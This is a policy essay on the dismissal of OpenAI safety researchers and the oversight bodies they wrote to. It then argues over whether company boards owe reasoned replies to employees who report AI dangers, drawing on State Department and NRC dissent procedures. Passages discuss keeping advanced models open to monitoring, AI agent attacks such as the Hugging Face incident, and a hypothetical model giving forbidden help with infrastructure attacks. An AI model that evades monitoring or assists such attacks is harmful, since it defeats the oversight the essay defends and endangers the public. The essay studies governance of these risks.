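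An earlier case may have made OpenAI cautious. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher it dismissed in April 2024, said in an interview that June that he had written a memo calling the company's security badly inadequate and had given it to a couple of directors after a serious security incident. He said the directors pressed executives about security, and he received a formal warning for going to the board. He also said OpenAI later told him that the memo was a major reason for his dismissal, along with a document he had shared with outside researchers. OpenAI denied that his concerns had led to his departure. thezvi suggests that giving him such an explicit reason made the company look worse, and that this may have affected how it treated Korbak, Balesni and Wang.

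If Aschenbrenner's account is right, his memo reached the board and the directors met the duty to consider. The only response he describes is the warning from human resources. But the account comes only from him, and the board has published nothing about it.

### The letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies

In the week after their dismissal, Korbak and two colleagues wrote to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, whose members are directors and can halt a release, and to two advisory bodies, the Safety Advisory Group and the Mission Advisory Council. They published the letter on 8 October. In it they gave their account of events and complained of rumours inside the company, including one about a board-level memo that they say nobody had raised with them. They also made three recommendations and asked OpenAI to circulate the letter to its staff.

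| What the letter recommended | How OpenAI's research leaders replied | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Give outside safety auditors a lasting place inside the company, as Altman promised on 12 September, and do not use the dismissals as a pretext for backing out | OpenAI is committed to this, is finalising contracts and will announce details in the coming weeks | Who the assessors will be and what they may see |
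| Keep advanced models open to monitoring, and do not go ahead with developments that make it harder while safety depends on it | Preserving this requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI, which already invests heavily in the research | Whether OpenAI would give up a more capable design if its rivals did not |
| Keep up open dialogue between its safety researchers and outside organisations, and set clear rules for it | OpenAI encourages critical debate, and many of its researchers already work with such organisations | What the rules are |

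For a corporate reply, this was quick and fairly specific. It also met part of the researchers' request, because they had urged OpenAI to reaffirm its open culture publicly and had not asked the committees to reply. OpenAI had already told staff in an internal memo that it "strongly" agreed with the recommendations. thezvi is unimpressed, arguing that OpenAI would have expressed strong support whether or not it felt any. Wang said publicly that she would see how it turned out.

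The reply is weakest on monitoring. The letter argued that OpenAI should stop making its models harder to monitor for as long as it relies on monitoring to keep them safe. OpenAI instead agreed that the whole industry needs to make a commitment. A company could honestly believe that and still release a less transparent model next month, because its competitors have not committed to anything either. In terms of the researcher's letter, OpenAI gave an outcome on the auditors but avoided addressing the failed threshold.

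OpenAI made some progress on the auditors within weeks. In late October it said it had run a pilot in which people from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, worked inside the company to assess its safety systems. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings METR could share. The pilot was also less than the continuing access Altman had promised.

When Anthropic announced its own arrangement with METR that month, it told employees to share information with the METR team except in certain categories, such as model architectures. Balesni might not have liked that rule, because his proposal was about architectures, but he would have known what he could not share before anyone examined his phone.

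### Who answered the letter

The letter had reached the company by Wednesday 7 October, when a research leader discussed it in the memo to staff. It presumably reached the Safety and Security Committee too, since the three researchers addressed it there, but it is not known whether the committee discussed it. None of the three bodies appears to have replied publicly, though any of them could have written to the researchers privately or questioned executives about the dismissals.

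OpenAI's research leaders answered instead of the committee, although it oversees their work too. They may well have been right about the dismissals, and they were better placed than part-time directors to discuss Astra's design. But the researchers would have learned much more about whether anyone independent had considered their letter if the committee had confirmed, even in one sentence, that it had reviewed the matter.

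Nobody negotiated with the three. The research leaders wrote that they did not believe a back and forth would be productive or lead to a resolution. Balesni had already invited OpenAI to send them any specific concerns, but predicted that it would not.

The law gave them little claim to anything better. SB 53's requirement for monthly updates did not help them because they wrote to the committees after OpenAI had dismissed them. If they had reported through the internal channel in September that a loss of monitoring created a catastrophic risk, and OpenAI had kept them on, the company would have owed them an update in October.

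Korbak says former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that employees will not tell auditors what is really going on. Both are reporting what they hear from friends, and both have a grievance. Current employees have largely kept quiet in public, which could reflect the fear Korbak and Wang describe or ordinary discretion about colleagues who just lost their jobs.

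### Inquiries since the dismissals

On 29 October, Representative Greg Casar of Texas and 19 other House Democrats wrote to Altman with some of the researchers' questions. Constantin reports that they asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or for talking to safety groups and oversight bodies. They asked the company to keep its most capable models paused until independent oversight is in place, and to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information.

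The lawmakers asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November. It is not clear whether OpenAI met that deadline. Companies are not obliged to answer letters from individual members of Congress, and a voluntary reply may be incomplete. OpenAI answered an earlier letter from Casar on 31 August, but according to the lawmakers, its reply did not mention the two employees who had warned executives about monitoring before the Hugging Face attack.

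None of the three researchers appears to have sued. If they brought a retaliation claim under California law, OpenAI could eventually have to prove in court the reasons it has kept private, but its lawyers would also be able to go through everything the three wrote to outsiders.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has more power than Casar to demand answers. On 16 November he sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company in San Francisco Superior Court, alleging a public nuisance and unfair competition. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the case centres on the Hugging Face attack, one of at least 80 cyber incidents counted by Bonta's office. No court has tested the allegations. Bonta wrote in his newsletter that week that OpenAI had "disregarded red flags", according to The News International's *California Attorney General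 gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). If he can show that those red flags included employees' warnings, and that the warnings reached the directors, his evidence may help shareholders with a claim of their own.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, the company responded to his subpoenas with some publicly available information, its own blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. His office says OpenAI has still not answered detailed questions about the incidents. Pusateri said OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general and would continue to do so, and that the suit singled out the company for a problem that every major AI developer has found.

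## The arguments for and against a duty to answer

AI companies have so far mostly decided for themselves whether an employee who reports a danger gets a reasoned answer. The argument for making it a duty has four premises:

1. Employees who build and test a dangerous product see the danger before anyone else.
2. Directors depend on executives for information, so they may never learn what those employees saw.
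3. Directors who have to give reasons are more likely to consider a concern properly.
4. The people outside the company who would be hurt have no other voice in the decision.

The case for a duty to answer depends mostly on the claim about giving reasons. If employees see dangers first and directors hear about them late, directors should receive and read the letter, but it doesn't follow that anyone should reply.

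### What employees see and directors miss

Korbak and colleagues told OpenAI's oversight bodies that people who work on safety "see risks before anyone else". They were defending their own profession, but they are almost certainly right about unreleased models, which only the developer's staff and invited testers can examine. Employees have less of an advantage once a product is on sale. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales (2010) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed 17 per cent of them, more than auditors or the SEC did, but journalists, industry regulators and others exposed most of the rest.

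Directors' dependence on executives is easier to show, as the Blue Bell and Boeing cases illustrate. But a company can fix that without replying to the employees who raise concerns, for instance through the quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires.

Companies that receive more internal reports seem to fare better. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch (2020) analysed more than a million reports that employees of listed American companies made through a hotline provider. Companies whose hotline use was one standard deviation higher had 6.9 per cent fewer pending lawsuits and paid 20.4 per cent less in settlements over three years. Well-run companies may encourage more reports, so the hotline may not have caused the difference. The figures also measure reports rather than replies, and there is little direct evidence on whether written replies make products safer.

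### Do reasons improve decisions?

Philip Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger (1989) tested something close to this by asking people for their thoughts on controversial political questions. Participants who expected to justify their views to a stranger whose opinions they did not know weighed the opposing arguments more carefully than those who expected their answers to stay confidential. But participants who had already committed to a position mostly looked for ways to defend it, and those who knew what their audience thought tended to move towards that view.

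A duty to answer is therefore likely to help only if directors must answer before they vote on the release. If they answer afterwards, they will probably produce a good defence of whatever they did. Even before the vote, they know exactly what the researcher thinks, which may tempt them to send a soothing reply. The experiment may not predict how directors would behave, because its participants were not directors and no lawyer edited their answers.

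Replies may also encourage employees to keep raising concerns. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018) reviewed how the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles dissent among its own staff. Harrison argues that a bad experience can discourage both the dissenter and her colleagues from speaking up again. A researcher who never hears back about a failed test has little reason to report the next one, even if the directors discussed her letter at length.

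### People outside the company

Outsiders can complain to regulators, sue after an injury or stop buying the product, so the claim that they have no other voice is too strong. But they generally lack information about a model before its release. To reduce that lack of information, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) recommended whistleblower protections, outside evaluation and public disclosure, none of which requires a reply to an employee.

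A researcher also represents the public imperfectly. Nobody elected her, and she may care far more about one danger than the people exposed to it do. If the company sends her a careful private answer, residents near the power station learn nothing from it. Their interests support a duty to answer mainly because the company might change its decision while preparing the answer, and would support it more strongly if a regulator also received a copy.

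### Five objections

The case against a duty to answer also rests on several claims:

1. It would divide directors' loyalty between the company and the employee.
2. Claimants could use written reasons against the company in court.
3. Replies could leak secrets.
4. A flood of weak complaints could crowd out the grave ones.
5. Replies would become a formality.

If directors owed the researcher a personal duty, they might try to satisfy her even when doing so harmed the company. But they can give her reasons without taking her side, just as they can respond to a shareholder's demand without becoming the shareholder's agents. Legislators could avoid most of the problem by placing the duty on the company and letting courts order only the missing reply. The objection would be much more serious if she could block the release whenever a judge found the reasons weak, because the judge would in effect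 be deciding when the company may sell its product.

The worry about litigation is realistic. If the company wrote that it knew the model had exceeded the threshold and accepted the risk, lawyers for people injured in a blackout would show that sentence to a jury. A company that expects this will write as little as possible. But the researcher's letter already shows what the company knew, and a sound explanation would help the defence.

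Employees who feel fairly treated also seem less likely to sue. Allan Lind and colleagues (2000) interviewed 996 people who had recently lost their jobs. About 1 per cent of those who thought the process had been very fair filed a claim for wrongful termination, compared with 17 per cent of those who thought it very unfair. The study did not cover lawsuits by injured people outside the company. A statute could stop those claimants from using a board's reply to prove fault, much as American courts generally exclude evidence of repairs that a company makes after an accident. Claimants would lose some useful evidence, but boards' replies would be more candid.

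Secrecy is a weak objection to replying when the researcher ran the test, because she already knows most of what a reply would discuss. The objection is stronger when the company's reasons depend on things she is not cleared to know, such as the design of a new safeguard. Homewood and colleagues, writing about outside reviews of AI companies, suggest recording which files people read, limiting access by role and using supervised document rooms. They also suggest that employees could receive lightly redacted findings under a confidentiality agreement. A company could use the same measures for a sensitive reply.

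A company could answer only the significant complaints, as federal agencies do with public comments, but someone would still have to read every complaint to identify the significant ones. That takes time from people who could be checking a serious complaint.

The objection that boards would send empty replies is the hardest to answer. A deadline encourages templates, and a board could later present a form letter as proof that it had considered a concern it never discussed. Defining an adequate answer would help, as the SEC's definition of "appropriate response" does for lawyers, but no definition can make directors think about the concern. A form letter would at least give the researcher something specific to show the attorney general, because it would clearly fail to mention the failed threshold. Two American public bodies have been answering their employees' dissents for decades, and their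 experience is especially relevant to the last two objections.

### The State Department's Dissent Channel

The Dissent Channel lets American diplomats and their colleagues tell the secretary of state that a policy is wrong. Berndt and Holzer trace it to the Vietnam War in *The State Department Dissent Channel*. In November 1970, more than 50 Foreign Service officers signed a letter opposing the invasion of Cambodia, and someone leaked it. President Nixon demanded that the department fire them immediately, but it did not. A year later, the department issued its first instructions for submitting dissents, which did not require anyone to act on them. The chair of the Open Forum, an association of younger officers, objected and asked for an office that would respond to each dissent's recommendations. The department created the channel in April 1972, about five months after issuing the instructions,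 and made its Policy Planning Staff responsible for responding.

The State Department's *Dissent Channel* (1998), an edition of the rules from its internal manual, lets employees dissent by telegram or memorandum without anyone's approval. An ambassador who is given such a message must promptly authorise its transmission, whether or not he agrees with it. The Policy Planning Staff, which advises the secretary, immediately sends copies to the secretary and a few other top officials. Its director must acknowledge the message within two working days and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60. The chair of the Open Forum checks the reply before it goes out, and the rules provide no appeal.

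Employees send few messages through the State Department's Dissent Channel. Berndt and Holzer count an average of almost nine a year between 1972 and 2017, with a record of 33 in 1977. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* also reports that the department receives few, but adds that classification makes them hard to count. The numbers may be low because most disagreements end in ordinary meetings, or because employees are afraid to use the channel.

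Some officers appear to fear dissenting, even though the 1998 rules prohibit reprisals, bar negative references to a dissent in performance reviews and let the inspector general investigate complaints. One officer wrote in The Foreign Service Journal (2015) that colleagues treat dissenting voices as "suspect, and possibly dangerous". A column in The Foreign Service Journal (2016) linked a decline in dissent to worries about promotion. Archer Blood, the consul whose staff sent what many call the first dissent message, lost his post in Dhaka within months. In January 2017 the White House warned State Department officials to quit if they disagreed with the president, according to a newspaper headline cited in *Stifling Dissent* (2020), a report by the Project On Government Oversight. These individual accounts don't show how often dissenters suffer.

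Berndt and Holzer write that dissent messages have prompted reviews, changed timetables and led to meetings with the secretary, though strong ones may not have changed policy at the time. Both worked for the department, and Holzer had overseen the channel. Outsiders cannot easily check their account of recent cases because the messages are still classified.

The channel works less well when it is used as a petition. In March 2025 more than 700 officials signed a dissent cable against the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. The Bulwark's *Hundreds of State Dept. Officials Sign Dissent Cable* reported the cable while the organisers were still collecting signatures. Officials who expect their reply to reach the press will probably write it with that audience in mind. The researcher's forty co-signatories add weight to her letter but may also make the answer less candid.

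### Differing professional opinions at the NRC

Employees and contractors of the NRC, which regulates nuclear plants, can file a differing professional opinion, a formal disagreement with a technical, legal or policy position that the agency has adopted. The NRC (2023) expects them to try informal discussion first. On the form, they explain what is wrong with the position, how serious the safety issue is, what might happen if nothing changes and what the agency should do instead.

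| Step | Who acts | Goal, in business days |
|---|---|---|
| Screen the form | Programme manager and the director of enforcement | 10 |
| Try to settle the matter informally | Programme manager, with the dissenter and the decision-maker | 10 |
| Appoint a panel, normally of three | Programme manager, director of enforcement, decision-maker and dissenter | 10 |
| Investigate and report | The panel | 75 |
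| Send a written decision with reasons | The head of the office or region responsible, or a deputy | 30 |
| Decide any appeal, with reasons | The agency's top staff official or, for some offices, the commissioners | 77 in total |

Several details make an empty reply harder to write. If the programme manager rejects a submission, he has to explain why. The dissenter can suggest panel members, one of whom normally joins. The panel agrees a summary of the issues with her before it starts, so nobody can later answer a different question. The panel should ignore her qualifications and motives. The final decision has to be detailed enough for an independent reader to understand its basis, but it need not follow the panel's advice, and contractors cannot appeal.

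Panels sometimes side with dissenters. NRC's *Columbia Generating Station White Finding DPO Panel Report* (2018) concerned an inspection of how a nuclear plant had packaged and shipped radioactive waste. The dissenter criticised the NRC for accepting the plant owner's review of how far the problem extended. The panel upheld that point because it could not understand why the agency had accepted the review.

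The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* is more critical, noting that a dissenter can nominate only one of at least three panel members, so her sympathisers can never form a majority. That is true, but a panel with such a majority would not be impartial either. In the 2017 case the paper discusses, the panel reported on 5 June, the responsible director decided on 28 June, and the NRC published the documents on 21 July. Outsiders could therefore check whether the director had answered the panel's findings, which is rarely possible with a Dissent Channel message.

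Harrison collected more than 400 concerns from staff, managers and outsiders about this process and a related one for draft documents. These included concerns about trust, independence and the effort spent on minor issues. The agency's records confirmed the complaints about slowness but contained no data to test the others. Harrison acknowledged that some employees may keep quiet because they expect negative consequences or doubt that the process will reach the right decision. In 2018, the NRC separately studied reprisals and their chilling effect, and it lists that study among the reasons for its 2023 revision.

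Slow and disproportionate responses remained a problem at the NRC. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Report on Improving NRC Organizational Culture* (2025) recommended faster decisions, more ways to settle a dispute without escalating it, and responses scaled to the safety significance of the issue. The NRC seems to struggle more with the work each dissent requires than with the number of dissents. AI companies may struggle with both, since an employee can use a chatbot to turn a vague worry into ten plausible pages within minutes.

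### What carries over to a company

A private company could copy most of the procedure, including the agreed summary, the panel member from the dissenter's list and the written reasons. Part-time directors could leave the first reply to a senior employee and answer only the most serious cases or appeals. Similarly, an advisory office writes the replies at the State Department, and the commissioners at the NRC hear only certain appeals. Boeing's ombudsperson programme is a partial precedent. According to Harrison's review, the drug company Pfizer also has an ombudsman, but its system concentrates on compliance.

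The timetables would not suit an AI company. If the researcher filed her letter of 1 March 2027 at the NRC, she could expect a decision in the second week of September, almost five months after the release on 14 April. At the State Department she could normally expect a reply between 12 April, two days before the release, and 24 May. The NRC's procedure for draft documents is a better model. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fission Stories #194* explains that an employee reviewing a draft who still disagrees after discussion can record her non-concurrence, which triggers a formal written response. An AI company could give the same right to employees who review the document that approves a release.

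Other differences weaken the comparison. Neither agency loses sales to a competitor while it investigates. Federal employees are much harder to dismiss than Californians who work at will. People generally cannot sue the federal government for damages over its policy choices, so its officials risk less by replying candidly. The public can request an agency's records, but not a company's. A company that adopted these procedures would therefore have stronger reasons to write evasive replies, and fewer outsiders would be able to notice them.

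### Why reasons do not lead to bargaining

None of this supports a duty to negotiate over the release. Giving reasons is valuable because it makes directors test their decision against the evidence. In bargaining, each side gives something up to get something it wants more. If the signatories and the company settled on a five-week delay, its length would depend partly on how badly the company needs its researchers, even though bargaining strength doesn't change how long engineers need to build the missing safeguards. Employees could also drop the demand in return for a pay rise, and the people near the power station would have no say.

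The best argument for bargaining is that directors can explain a bad decision well and still carry it out. Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies respond to loud objections from staff because they fear losing those employees. Unionisation could make that pressure more regular. But this would give employees power over a public danger, and supporters have to explain why employees in particular should have it. Employees have a better claim to bargain over the conditions for honest testing, such as enough time, access to outside experts and the right to refuse to sign a result they think is wrong, because these concern their own work. An agreement on them would also make the directors' reasons more reliable.

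### Three narrower duties

The objections are stronger against a duty to answer everyone than against a limited one. A company could give reasoned replies to severe concerns and only acknowledge the rest. According to Harrison, the Federal Aviation Administration limits formal non-concurrence to "serious operational or legal concerns" and substantive flaws in the process. The NRC's senior managers rejected a similar limit because they preferred to keep the process open to everyone and spend less effort on minor issues.

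A severity threshold protects the directors' time, but whoever applies it could use it to suppress an inconvenient report. The company should therefore have to explain any decision that a concern is not severe. A list of recognised dangers would miss new ones, so the rule also needs a category for unforeseen serious harm.

A company could instead leave the reply to *independent directors*, who hold no executive post and did not plan the release. They are less likely than the head of testing to have already committed to a position, which matters if the experiments on accountability apply here. But they are also worse informed, and unless they can hire their own expert, they may sign an answer that the head of testing wrote. The members of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could face the same problem.

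An appeal to an *outside body*, such as a regulator or an evaluator chosen in advance, would provide the most independence. The body's role could be limited to deciding whether the company had answered the concern, leaving the board to decide whether the model was safe. An outside appeal would also cost more, take longer and expose more secrets. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at listed companies between 2000 and 2020. They also describe stronger powers, such as delaying certain actions until the company complies with its framework in key areas, which would give the outside body a much larger role than checking replies.

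For a release six weeks away, the severity threshold is the most practical of the three options because it needs no new institution. Independent directors would be better suited to write the response when the report accuses the executives who would otherwise answer it. An outside appeal makes most sense when the company has refused to treat a concern as severe, because the employee could then be left without a reasoned answer about the danger itself.

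### The researcher's letter under a severity threshold

Suppose the company's framework promises a reasoned reply, before release, to any covered employee who submits evidence that a model exceeds one of the framework's thresholds. A screening officer outside the release team decides within five working days whether a report qualifies. An executive who is not responsible for the launch writes the reply.

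The researcher sends her letter and test results on Monday 1 March. The officer accepts them by 8 March because they identify the model, the test and the threshold. Two days later, she and the officer agree on a one-sentence summary: the model gave more help with attacks on critical infrastructure than is permitted, and the release plan does not include the stronger safeguards. The company reruns the test and replies on Friday 2 April. It sends the same answer to her forty colleagues, although most of them could not have demanded one. The users' group gets no answer because the promise covers only employees.

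If the first test was faulty, the company says what went wrong, and she can check the explanation against her own data. If engineers have added safeguards, she reads the sensitive details in a supervised room and learns whether the safeguards address what she found. Either way, she may disagree, and the company may still release the model on 14 April.

The third possibility is that the model exceeds the threshold, the safeguards are not ready and the company wants to release it anyway. To answer honestly, the executive would have to write that the company is knowingly departing from a framework that SB 53 requires it to follow, and no competent lawyer would let him send that letter. The company could instead delay the release, or openly change the framework and publish its justification. It could also lie to the employee, but she has the test results and could take them, with the reply, to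 the attorney general.
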